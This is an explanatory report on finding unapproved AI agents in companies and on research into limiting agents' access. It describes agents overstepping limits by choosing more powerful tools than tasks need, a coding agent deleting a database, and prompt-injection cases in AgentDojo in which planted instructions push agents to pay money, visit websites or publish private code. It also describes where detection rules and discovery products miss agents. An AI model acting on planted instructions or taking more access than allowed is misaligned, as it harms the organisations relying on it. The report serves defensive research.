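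An employee can also connect an outside agent to company data through OAuth. For example, she might sign up for a meeting assistant and click "Allow" on a page that lists the scopes it requests. The assistant can then read her mail and calendar. It runs on its supplier's servers, so she installs nothing on her laptop.

Other agents, like the coding tool that deleted PocketOS's database, run on the laptop itself. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that a working agent can be a few dozen lines of Python. It has no installer or product name, so a software inventory lists only Python. An agent can also use its user's permissions to install packages, schedule scripts and start other agents.

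Canale and Soulis model how such items could multiply. Suppose a company retires a share δ of its unapproved scripts, tools and agents each month. A share φ of the stock consists of items that can themselves create more, and each of those creates σ new items a month. The stock grows exponentially if

σφ > δ

In their illustrative example, σφ is 0.10 and employees' own agents add half an item per person per month. If the company retires 5% of the stock each month, the stock grows without limit. At 15%, it settles at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 items per employee. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so although the model explains why retirement matters, it can't be used to tell whether any real company is past the threshold.

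An agent can also keep running after its approval has lapsed. Suppose an analyst builds an agent that sends a weekly sales report, then leaves the company. If the agent uses her own login, it will probably stop when the company closes her account. If it has a service account or an API key, it keeps running, and the register may still list her as its owner. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey report *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) found that 59% of respondents clearly documented each agent's purpose, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and only 19% were highly confident that they retired agents fully.

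### What the surveys can support

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in an April headline that 82% of enterprises in the same survey "have unknown AI agents in their environments". In a later article, it reported the narrower finding that 82% had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT staff hadn't known about. These agents were no longer unknown by the time of the survey, and some of the "workflows" may not have been agents.

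The Alliance collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into agents, and 82% had found an unknown agent. If everyone answered both questions, at least half must have been in both groups. The two answers can both be reasonable, though the Alliance calls them a contradiction. A security team that finds one unknown agent among 200 has some grounds for confidence, and a team may find none because it never searched. The stronger evidence is that 41% of respondents had found unknown agents more than once, which suggests that one search didn't solve the problem.

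Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on AI model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Forty percent named business applications with built-in automation, and 40% named workflows developers had created. A company that searches only its cloud accounts would miss many of these agents.

Delinea, which sells access-management software, asked a different question and found a lower figure: 53% of organisations in its survey regularly encountered unauthorised AI tools and agents accessing company systems, according to Help Net Security's *The hidden risk of non-human identities in AI adoption* (2026). That figure includes tools that aren't agents. Delinea also found that 82% were confident they could discover non-human accounts with access to production systems, but fewer than a third checked the activity of such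 accounts and agents in real time.

These surveys are reasonable evidence that security staff in many companies have found agents they hadn't known about. They can't show how many such agents a typical company has, how many are dangerous, or whether a sponsor's product would find them. The Alliance doesn't describe its 418 respondents as a random sample, and people who already worry about agents may be more likely to answer a survey about them. The 82% could therefore be off by more than the margin of error for a random sample of that size, which is about four percentage points.

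Measurements of machines don't depend on what survey respondents know or admit. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's data from nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect the two. The vendor's machines may not be typical either, and an MCP server shows only that someone has prepared tools for an agent.

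### Elastic's rule for new Bedrock agents

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service for running AI models and building agents on them. When someone creates an agent there, AWS records a `CreateAgent` event in CloudTrail, its log of API calls. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Agent Created by IAM User or Root* searches the past six minutes of that log for successful `CreateAgent` calls and alerts only if the caller's identity type is `IAMUser` or `Root`.

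An IAM user is an account inside AWS with its own password or access keys, which stay valid until someone changes them. The root user owns the whole AWS account. Most other callers use a role, which gives them temporary credentials, and CloudTrail records their identity type as `AssumedRole`. The table shows how the rule treats five cases.

| Who creates the agent | Identity type | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
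| An engineer with her own long-lived access key | `IAMUser` | Yes |
| Someone signed in as the root user | `Root` | Yes |
| An engineer who signed in through the company's single sign-on | `AssumedRole` | No |
| The company's approved deployment program | `AssumedRole` | No |
| An intruder using a stolen role session | `AssumedRole` | No |

Elastic excludes roles because its customers deploy software differently, and a rule that covered roles would raise false alarms about routine deployments. This makes sense for a rule that thousands of companies might install unchanged. But the exclusion also means the rule misses engineers who sign in through single sign-on, who are among the people most likely to build an agent without asking. If a company has moved all its staff to single sign-on and locked away the root password, the rule will almost never raise an alert, however many agents the staff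 build.

A single company can do better because it knows its own deployment roles. It can list the few roles that may create agents and alert on every other caller, whatever the identity type. Elastic also recommends using AWS policies to allow only specific deployment roles to create agents. Once such a policy is in place, a refused `CreateAgent` call is a useful warning that someone tried to create an agent, but Elastic's rule misses refused calls because it matches only successful ones.

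Elastic rates the rule low severity, with a risk score of 21 out of 100. Creating an agent does no harm by itself, and developers sometimes do it with their own keys while experimenting. Elastic notes that using those keys in production is still a misconfiguration, because a role should create the agent there. The alert is therefore worth following up even when the agent is harmless.

Analysts can start an investigation from the log event, which can include the agent's name, its model and the instructions its builder wrote. It can also show whether the agent may call a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand. A function in another company's AWS account deserves particular attention, because the agent could send data there. Elastic also tells analysts to check whether the same person connected the agent to more functions or to a document store within the next hour.

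This rule doesn't alert on those later changes. If an engineer gives an approved agent a new function that sends payments, CloudTrail records a different event from `CreateAgent`. The rule also can't find agents created before the company installed it, or a script that sends prompts to a Bedrock model and carries out the replies itself, since neither produces a new `CreateAgent` event.

### What Okta's discovery collects

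Okta sells Identity Security Posture Management (ISPM), a product that looks for risky accounts and permissions. Okta's *AI agent discovery* explains how ISPM searches for agents through employees' browsers, agent-building platforms and software on employees' devices.

| Source | What Okta records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Okta's extension for Chrome | The application that asked for access, the application that holds the data, the scopes, the browser user, and the dates of first and last use | Other browsers, personal devices, and agents that use an API key |
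| Agent-building platforms | The agent's owner, status and permissions | Platforms the company hasn't connected |
| CrowdStrike Falcon, a security program on devices | Agents and the MCP servers they connect to | Devices without CrowdStrike |

The browser extension suits the meeting assistant because it captures the employee's consent even though the assistant runs elsewhere. It works only in Chrome browsers that the company manages. According to Okta's *Set up the Secure Access Monitor plugin for Google Chrome*, the company must enrol those browsers with Google, and managing the laptops with another company's software isn't enough. If an employee clicks "Allow" on her own phone, the extension won't capture that consent. It probably also misses consents that people gave before the company installed it, including those that agents still use through refresh tokens.

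Okta's *Shadow AI apps* says the extension captures consents "in real time", but administrators see them later. The extension sends its records after collecting ten or after an hour, according to Okta's version history. ISPM then updates its data daily, and the first results can take two days to appear, according to *Discover shadow AI agents using the SAM plugin*. An agent given permission to read a mailbox on Monday morning could copy all of it before anyone sees the entry on Tuesday.

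Okta adds an "AI" label to consents that may belong to agents, and its instructions tell administrators to filter the list by that label. The filter then hides any agent that Okta failed to label, along with calendars, signature tools and other ordinary applications. Okta gives no error rate for the label. A company could check for missed agents by reviewing a sample of the unlabelled consents each month, starting with those that allow changes to data.

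The name beside a consent can also be wrong. Okta's *Assess AI agents that have privileged OAuth scopes* warns that the "browser user" is whoever was signed in to the browser at the time, and may not be the person who granted access. If two colleagues share a computer, the security team could contact the wrong one.

Okta's documentation doesn't make clear which agent-building platforms its product covers. One page lists Agentforce and Copilot Studio as supported and mentions Amazon Bedrock only in the text. Okta's *Discover AI agents in managed apps* says the product can find only Agentforce agents, but that page is probably out of date. Customers can test this by building a harmless agent on each platform they use and checking whether the product finds it.

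Okta's claims about its analysis also vary. It says ISPM performs "a deep analysis" of what each agent can do. But when Okta announced that all ISPM customers would receive agent discovery, it said discovery only shows where the agents are. It recommended a separate product, Okta for AI Agents, to customers who want to learn what the agents can connect to and do. Okta also said that discovery through CrowdStrike was still in early access. None of these pages gives the share of a company's agents that the product finds, so its coverage remains a vendor's claim.

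### Deciding that an account is an agent

An agent built in Copilot Studio appears in that platform's list of agents. An account called `svc-report` that reads the accounting system every night is much harder to classify, because it could belong to an agent or to a script someone wrote in 2015.

Canale and Soulis define an agent as software that calls a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to carry them out. The accounting system's log shows only the actions, because the program's calls go to a model on another company's servers or on the program's own machine.

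Behaviour patterns can't always fill this gap. Canale and Soulis describe a "behavioural twin", a program that behaves exactly like an agent but contacts a service unrelated to AI. If an agent queries a model to decide what to do and then runs a command, its twin might query a package index and run the same command. A rule based only on the running programs and the number and timing of their connections must either flag both or miss both. To distinguish them, the rule must also include which service each program contacts.

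They built a detector for Windows laptops, Agent Detector, that combines both kinds of evidence. It looks for a program that connects to a known AI service and also starts a command shell, directly or through another program. It also checks installed software, settings and traces of recent use. It recognises AI services from a catalogue of 184 addresses and address ranges.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, running the set five times on one workstation. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin, while Agent Detector flagged none and detected every agent in most runs. Canale and Soulis wrote both the detector and the test, and they say the test is too small to rank detectors. The results support their narrower point that the identity of the remote service can separate an agent from its twin.

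Agent Detector can miss an agent if it scans at the wrong time. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector relies on the name the program looked up, which Windows keeps for only one to five minutes. In the test, a single scan caught an intermittently running agent only about a third of the time. At that rate, eight independent hourly scans would all miss it about 4% of the time ((2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.04). But the scans aren't independent for an agent that runs for two minutes at twenty past each hour, and scans on the hour might never catch it. Agent Detector also misses agents in WSL 2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows.

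Microsoft's Defender avoids part of the classification problem by looking for agents on a list of supported products, but an agent that someone wrote for herself won't match that list. Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so an engineer who runs the same coding tool on two laptops counts as having two agents. This makes it easy to find the right machine.

A company can apply the same reasoning to `svc-report`. A label from the platform that hosts the account is conclusive. Connections from the account's server to an AI provider are good evidence if nothing else runs on that server. An account name that contains "bot", or a burst of calls at night, is weak evidence because ordinary scripts have these too. If only weak evidence is available, someone has to find and read the program that uses the account.

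### The unapproved-agent rule

Once the company has classified what it sees, the rule itself is short.

```
for each account, connected application or program seen in the past day:
    kind = "agent", "not an agent" or "unclear", based on the evidence

    if kind is "unclear":
        put it on a list for investigation
    else if kind is "agent":
        entry = the agent's entry in the register

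        if there is no entry:
            raise an alert: unapproved agent
        else if the entry has expired or its owner has left:
            raise an alert: agent without a valid approval
```

Four invented examples show the possible results.

| Seen in the past day | Evidence that it is an agent | Entry in the register | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent | Entra labels it as an agent | Valid, with a current owner | No alert |
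| A meeting assistant with access to an employee's mailbox | Its supplier describes it as an agent | None | Alert |
| `svc-report`, reading the accounting system | Only its working hours | None | Investigation |
| A Bedrock agent from last year's sales project | AWS has a record of its creation | The owner left in June | Alert |

The lookup should use an identifier that the agent's builder can't choose freely. Anyone can name a new agent "Invoice agent", but AWS assigns each Bedrock agent its own ID. For an application connected through OAuth, the company can use the client ID that the application presents when it asks for access. All the application's users share that ID, so the entry should also list who may use the application and with which scopes. Otherwise, approving the meeting assistant for one employee's calendar would also approve it for the finance director's mailbox.

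The check for departed owners needs a list from the personnel system of people who have left. Without that list, the Bedrock agent in the table would pass the check every day, because its entry still has an owner's name.

The rule can find an agent only after the agent's activity appears in a log. An agent that runs once a quarter may keep its credentials for weeks before the rule detects it. The company should therefore also compare the register with the full list of agents on each platform, including those that have not run. This comparison also finds approved agents that no longer exist but whose credentials may still work.

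A company can also estimate how many agents it has missed if it has two separate ways of finding them. Suppose the browser extension finds 40 connected agents and the mail system's own list of connected applications shows 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The extension found 24 of the mail system's 30, or 80%. If it found the same share of all connected agents, the total is about

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

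The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 agents, so about four of the estimated 50 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method works only if being on one list makes an agent no more or less likely to be on the other. Both sources would miss a script that uses an API key, so the true number of agents could be much higher.

### After the alert

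The security team first needs to find someone who can explain the agent. The builder platform may list its creator, the OAuth record lists a user, and a device usually belongs to someone. For a service account, the company may have to look up who created it or last changed its password. If nobody recognises the agent, the team can disable its credentials for a day and see who reports a problem. That is risky for an agent that runs payroll, so the team should first check what the agent has been doing.

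How quickly to act on an unapproved agent depends on what it can access. An agent that only reads public web pages can keep running while its owner answers a few questions, but one that can change suppliers' bank details should lose that permission before anyone questions the owner.

If the agent is useful and its access matches its task, the company can approve it. The company should then record the agent's owner, purpose and next review date in the register, and add every credential the agent holds to the credential map. Approval should be a separate decision from discovery. Okta's product partly separates the two, since registering an agent gives it the status "Staged" and an administrator still has to activate it. Okta doesn't say on its discovery pages that the agent stops working in the meantime, so an administrator who wants to suspend it should check that its tokens no longer work.

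Many agents will be neither approved as they are nor removed. The meeting assistant, for example, may have asked for permission to read and send mail when it needs only the calendar. If the supplier offers calendar-only access, the security team can revoke the existing consent and let the employee reconnect the assistant with that scope. If not, the company has to decide whether the meeting notes are worth giving the assistant access to the mailbox.

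To remove an agent, the team should save its settings and logs, cancel its credentials, and then delete it. Deleting the agent first may leave someone else with a working API key and destroy the instructions that an investigator needs. Elastic's advice for a rogue Bedrock agent includes reviewing its connections to functions and checking those functions for malicious code, because a function can remain after the agent is deleted.

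Canale and Soulis argue against automatic blocking because it pushes employees towards channels that are harder to see. They cite a mathematical model in which banning AI tools left nearly as much risk as the baseline measures did, though that result depends on the model's assumptions. When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice that they must acknowledge. Canale and Soulis don't test whether this notice changes anyone's behaviour. For a well-meaning employee who didn't know the policy, a notice and a quick route to approval seem a sensible first response. A notice doesn't help with the sales report agent whose owner left in June, because nobody will read it.

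## Experiments on giving agents only the access a task needs

AI agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did this in more than 30% of cases.

### How often agents choose too much access

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) test agents on their benchmark, ToolPrivBench. Each scenario gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three are narrow tools with limited authority, and three are powerful tools with more. In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager. A narrow tool makes the change through the normal HR process, while a powerful one writes directly to the employee database and skips the usual checks.

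The narrow tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, in which it can retry the same tool, try another narrow one, switch to a powerful one or stop. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying every narrow one. An agent's score is the share of scenarios in which this happens.

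The design works only if the narrow tools are good enough for the task, since an agent would otherwise have a good reason to use a powerful one. Two AI models first judged every tool from its description, and a scenario was kept only if both found all six tools sufficient. Two human reviewers then checked the remaining scenarios, and a third helped settle disagreements.

The six models above 30% were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-v3.2. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored lower, and GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

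In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models, seven of them from the original test. They added a count of the scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool at any point.

| Model | Original score | Follow-up, same score | Follow-up, powerful tool at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
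| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

Several models look different when judged by the last column. Kimi K2.5 looks fairly careful on the original score, at 18.0%, but it used a powerful tool in 87.3% of scenarios. It usually tried each of the three narrow tools once, got an error each time and then switched to a powerful one. The original score doesn't count these switches. A second call to any narrow tool would have worked, although the agent couldn't be sure of that.

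Llama's score fell from 55.9% to 12.9% between the two experiments. In the follow-up, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, so its low score partly reflects a failure to finish the task. The follow-up also used a different tool order and different servers. Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition only once, so a difference of a few points in this table isn't a good reason for a company to choose one model over another.

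Most of the over-privileged choices followed an error. When the tools worked on the first try, Qwen3-8B used a powerful one in only 8.1% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 shows the same pattern in the original data. Of its 53 over-privileged cases, it chose a powerful tool immediately in 5, after one narrow tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. A test in which every tool works would therefore miss most over-privileged choices.

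Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. Stopping this early would be a problem in an overnight job, but it is sensible when a person can look into the failure before anything irreversible happens.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop models from choosing more access than a task needs. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Harmful behaviour fell sharply in both, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Changing an employee's manager is a harmless request, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to handle this one differently.

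Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools and penalised early escalation. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its results on tests of general knowledge and mathematics changed little. The training scenarios were new but followed the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller with a company's own tools.

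### Five levels at which to narrow access

A company can also take the choice away from the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five levels at which least privilege can apply. The examples use the invoice agent from the background section.

| Level | What the company limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | The agent sees tools for mail and invoices, but none for payments |
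| Invocation | Whether the current step may use a tool | The agent can't edit an invoice while it is still searching for the supplier's email |
| Argument | The object, recipient or amount in a call | The agent can edit invoice 4127 and no other |
| Data | How much a tool returns to the model | The mail tool returns the supplier's message without the bank details in it |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | A sub-agent that reads a scanned invoice can open that one file and can't change anything |

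Removing permissions an agent never uses, as in the worked map, narrows its access for all tasks at once, but the company has to work out a limit on the argument again for each task.

### AgenTRIM: filtering the tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between a model and its tools and works mostly at the inventory and invocation levels. Before the agent goes into use, AgenTRIM reads the agent's code to find its tools, tests each one, and writes a plain description of what it actually does. It also labels each tool as low or high risk. By default, tools that only read are low risk and those that make lasting changes are high risk.

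When the agent is working, AgenTRIM repeats four steps:

1. The model proposes one or more tool calls.
2. If all the proposed tools are low risk, every low-risk tool stays available. If all are high risk, only those tools are available. If the proposal mixes the two, AgenTRIM allows only low-risk tools and leaves the others for a later step.
3. A second model, the judge, approves or rejects each high-risk call. It sees a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.
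4. AgenTRIM runs the approved calls and updates the summary.

Suppose the invoice agent opens a file with a planted instruction to send money. If the model then proposes a payment, the judge compares the payment with a summary that describes correcting an invoice, and should reject it. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge helps because the planted instruction may already have influenced that reasoning. But AgenTRIM writes the summary partly from tool outputs, so text from the same file could still affect the judge.

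Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office work and the chat application Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions with planted instructions. The agent ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The attack results below are for the type of planted instruction that succeeded most often against the unprotected agent.

| | Without AgenTRIM | With AgenTRIM |
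|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 24.3% | 2.3% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 60.4% | 69.2% |
| Average time per task | 4.92 seconds | 8.84 seconds |

AgenTRIM also roughly doubled the running cost, because its judge and summaries need extra model calls. Security controls rarely increase the number of completed tasks. AgenTRIM probably did because the summary helps the agent keep track of its progress, since completion fell significantly when Betser and colleagues removed it. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, AgenTRIM cut successful attacks from 35.9% to 2.9%, but the agent completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks than before.

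Repeating the user's request to the model, a much simpler defence, did about as well on ordinary work. The agent completed 78.5% of tasks when it was not under attack, but 11.9% of attacks still succeeded.

Most of the remaining successful attacks used one planted instruction, which told the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM treats web browsing as low risk because browsing only reads data, so the judge never checked the request. The instruction worked in about half of the 21 Slack tasks that contained it. The benchmark counts the visit as a successful attack, but in a company the agent could also reveal confidential data in the address it requests. Betser and colleagues accept that reading some data, such as medical records, can be high risk, and suggest that each organisation set its own risk labels.

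When Betser and colleagues labelled every tool as low risk, many more attacks succeeded, and when they labelled every tool as high risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks. The attacks came from a benchmark published in 2024, before AgenTRIM existed, so the 2.3% figure doesn't show how AgenTRIM would perform against an attacker who had studied its judge.

### PAuth: deriving permissions from the wording of the task

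AgenTRIM still relies on a model to evaluate each high-risk call as it happens. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead present PAuth, a system in which each receiving service determines in advance which calls the user's task requires. PAuth can check the arguments of a call, including the amount and recipient, which an ordinary OAuth scope does not restrict.

Their example is the request "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". PAuth handles it as follows:

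1. The user submits the task, and both banks receive its wording.
2. A language model at Chase translates the wording into the call that Chase should expect. In simplified form, this is transfer(from user, to Citi, amount = Citi balance / 4).
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed "envelope", which records where the figure came from and which the agent can't alter unnoticed.
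4. The agent asks Chase to pay $100 to Citi. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4 and accepts the payment.

If the agent tried to pay $101, or to pay someone else, Chase would ask the user before doing anything. The agent keeps no permission after the task is finished. The check would still work if someone had taken control of the agent, because Chase doesn't have to trust it.

An envelope proves where a value came from but not that the value is right. If an attacker writes the email about invoice 4127, a signature from the mail service shows only that the amount came from that email. Sharma and colleagues assume that each service reports its own data accurately, which is reasonable for a bank balance, but a mail service can accurately report an email whose contents are false.

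To evaluate PAuth, Sharma and colleagues extended AgentDojo into a benchmark called AuthBench, with 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial calls. Of the tasks, 26 required at least five tool calls. The adversarial calls changed a value, substituted a different tool or skipped a condition such as a spending limit. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls.

Even if the 100 tasks had been a random sample of a company's work, a perfect result would be compatible with PAuth wrongly interrupting as many as 3% of all tasks (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tasks were not a random sample, and Sharma and colleagues assume throughout that the user's wording is unambiguous. They acknowledge that the language model may make translation errors on harder tasks, but expect most errors to cause an unnecessary question to the user, because PAuth refuses any unexpected call.

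PAuth uses a language model only once at each service, when the task arrives. Later checks are fixed computations, so they shouldn't add the delay of a model call at every step, as AgenTRIM's judge can. Adoption is the bigger practical obstacle, because each service has to run a language model, read the user's task and sign the values it returns. A company therefore can't introduce PAuth by changing only its own agents. An old accounting system that accepts a password would remain as exposed as before.

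### Mandatory rules and their limits

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a mandatory access control framework for agents, in which an organisation sets rules that neither users nor programs can change. Yang and colleagues cite it on several ways of gaining excess authority: taking over another user's access, gaining administrator access, exploiting a confused deputy (a program tricked into misusing its own authority), and collusion, in which agents combine permissions that no single agent should hold together.

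Because such rules operate outside the model, they hold even when it makes a bad choice, but they can still allow more than a task needs. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an agent has a $500 spending limit. If the user asks it to pay $100, a payment of $499 stays within the limit but is not what the user wanted. ToolPrivBench measures the same gap for tools by letting agents use all six and recording which one they pick. A company could therefore use mandatory rules to set the outer limit and a method like PAuth to check each task within it.

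### Elastic least privilege: making access cost something

The elastic proposal by Parkinson and colleagues is meant to both influence and limit the agent's choice. Their example is a coding agent connected to GitHub with a common type of token. The agent has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools.

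In this scheme, the agent starts each task with a small baseline of access. It can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowed access uses up a budget that refills over time, and the agent sees how much budget the access would use before it chooses. It can save budget by returning access early. A separate service, the issuer, hands out the credentials and takes back all borrowed access if the budget runs out.

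The organisation also sets a ceiling, which no budget can exceed. One of its rules forbids a session to combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information or make changes outside. Access gets more expensive as the agent approaches such a combination. The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ(h × w), with s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where the sum covers everything the agent has borrowed. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The fraction φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has.

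For example, an agent might have to repair a public program that no longer builds. It reads public issue reports, which are untrusted input, so φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to change the public code adds a way to affect the outside world, so s rises to 3, and reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that starts with read access, adds write access only for the last six of 20 minutes and then returns both uses 93 units. Taking both at the start for all 20 minutes would use 240.

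In a second example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The ceiling blocks publication because the session already contains untrusted input and sensitive data. But the agent can still read eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before its budget runs out. The agent can't get around the block by giving up its access to private code before publishing, because the session keeps its history. The ceiling also blocks a developer who legitimately wants to move private code to a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception.

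The budget offers little protection against sudden damage. Holding an administrator's permission for nine seconds, about as long as the PocketOS deletion took, would use roughly two of the 600 units at the example's rates. Parkinson and colleagues therefore put deletion under the ceiling and recommend doing the same for anything irreversible, or requiring approval for each use.

Both examples come from a small simulation with prices chosen to illustrate the idea, and Parkinson and colleagues say its results aren't empirical. The limits hold only if every credential the agent can use comes from the issuer. An agent that used a token forgotten in a file would bypass the budget and the ceiling, which is one reason to combine the scheme with a credential broker.

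### Testing whether agents respond to the price

In the follow-up on ToolPrivBench, Parkinson and colleagues tested one part of the proposal. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", but did not enforce it. They compared this with instructing the agent to follow least privilege and to retry at the same privilege level after an error. The following results are for Qwen3.5-397B, the model whose safe completion improved most.

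| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished with narrow tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the early use of powerful tools but barely changed how often the agent eventually used one. One scenario, in which the agent had to publish an article, shows why. With no extra information, the agent got one error and then used a powerful tool. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools, got three errors and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool, which worked.

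The labels' content mattered, because an irrelevant note about each tool's response time didn't reduce early escalation in any model. But Llama completed only 45.2% of tasks with the labels, compared with 82.0% without them. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, the instruction alone led to more safe completions than the instruction and labels together.

Agents in this test had unusually good information because the cost labels separated narrow tools from powerful ones in every scenario. In a smaller test on two models, the labels kept most of their effect when 30% of the costs were random. Small labeling mistakes are therefore tolerable, but the result suggests that an agent will follow a wrong label. Anyone who can edit the tool descriptions could give a dangerous tool a low cost label.

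Nobody has yet shown that the full elastic scheme works. The follow-up had no budget, time limit or ceiling, and the agent faced no penalty for ignoring a high cost. An agent that would lose its access when the budget ran out might be more careful, or it might give up on tasks it could have finished.

### Results from simulated tools

None of these results comes from agents doing a company's real work. ToolPrivBench uses invented tools and scripted errors, and AgentDojo simulates its bank, mailboxes and chat channels. Sharma and colleagues also ran PAuth on several computers exchanging envelopes over a network, but they still used benchmark tasks.

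Simulation makes it safe to let an agent misuse a database, and it lets researchers know that a narrower tool would have worked. In a company, an error may mean that the narrower tool can't do the job. A company's tools also overlap only partly, so it may be unclear which one has the least access sufficient for a task. Yang and colleagues suggest further tests with working tools in isolated environments, larger sets of tools, and tasks that need several of them.

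The success rates of AgenTRIM and PAuth aren't directly comparable either. AgenTRIM's figures measure how often a complete agent finished its task and how often attacks on it succeeded, while PAuth's measure whether its checks accepted the right calls and blocked the wrong ones. Even if every call in a task passes the checks, the task can still fail because the agent makes a mistake or stops before finishing.

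### Who writes the policy

Every control that restricts an agent needs someone to decide what the agent may do, but the people who know the work best often know little about permissions. A sales manager who builds an agent in an afternoon, for example, is unlikely to write correct rules for each tool. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that this kind of control requires a comprehensive policy, and that errors in the policy can create vulnerabilities or break the agent's functions.

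Asking the user for permission each time shifts the decision to the user but doesn't solve the problem. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Some of those requests were surely legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but a person who almost always clicks "approve" may not notice a request that should be denied.

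Betser and colleagues reduce the work to one label per tool, which a model assigns. Most owners can understand and check a rule that separates tools that read from tools that make changes. The successful website attacks show where the default fails, and correcting it still takes someone who knows that reading a web page can be dangerous.

PAuth needs no written policy, because the user's request serves as the permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* objects that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, because OAuth grants too much even when the request is clear. They suggest that the agent restate an unclear task for the user to confirm.

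The PAuth researchers are right about OAuth, but much office work starts with vague requests like "sort out the problem with this supplier". For such a request, the agent's permissions are whatever the user confirms, so the user has to notice if they are too broad. Manipulation is easier to contain because PAuth derives permissions from the submitted task, so an instruction planted in an email the agent reads later can't widen them. It still could if an employee copies the email's text into the request. PAuth relies on users to review each task carefully before submitting it, though this means one review per task instead of one per call.

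In the elastic scheme, an agent's owner decides how much the agent may borrow, and the security team sets the ceiling. Parkinson and colleagues argue that the prices don't need to be exact, because the ceiling holds whatever they are. Bad prices would interrupt the owner too often or let the agent hold too much access for too long. However, the labels that show which tools handle sensitive data or can send information outside must be correct, because the ceiling depends on them.

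When an agent uses up its budget, the issuer combines the agent's pending requests into a single question for the owner. In the simulated attack, the owner would see one request for access to 22 private repositories during a task that was supposed to summarise public issues, which is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts. Parkinson and colleagues want the issuer to write the explanation from its own records, because a manipulated agent could make the request sound reasonable. They propose user studies to measure how often owners would still approve it.

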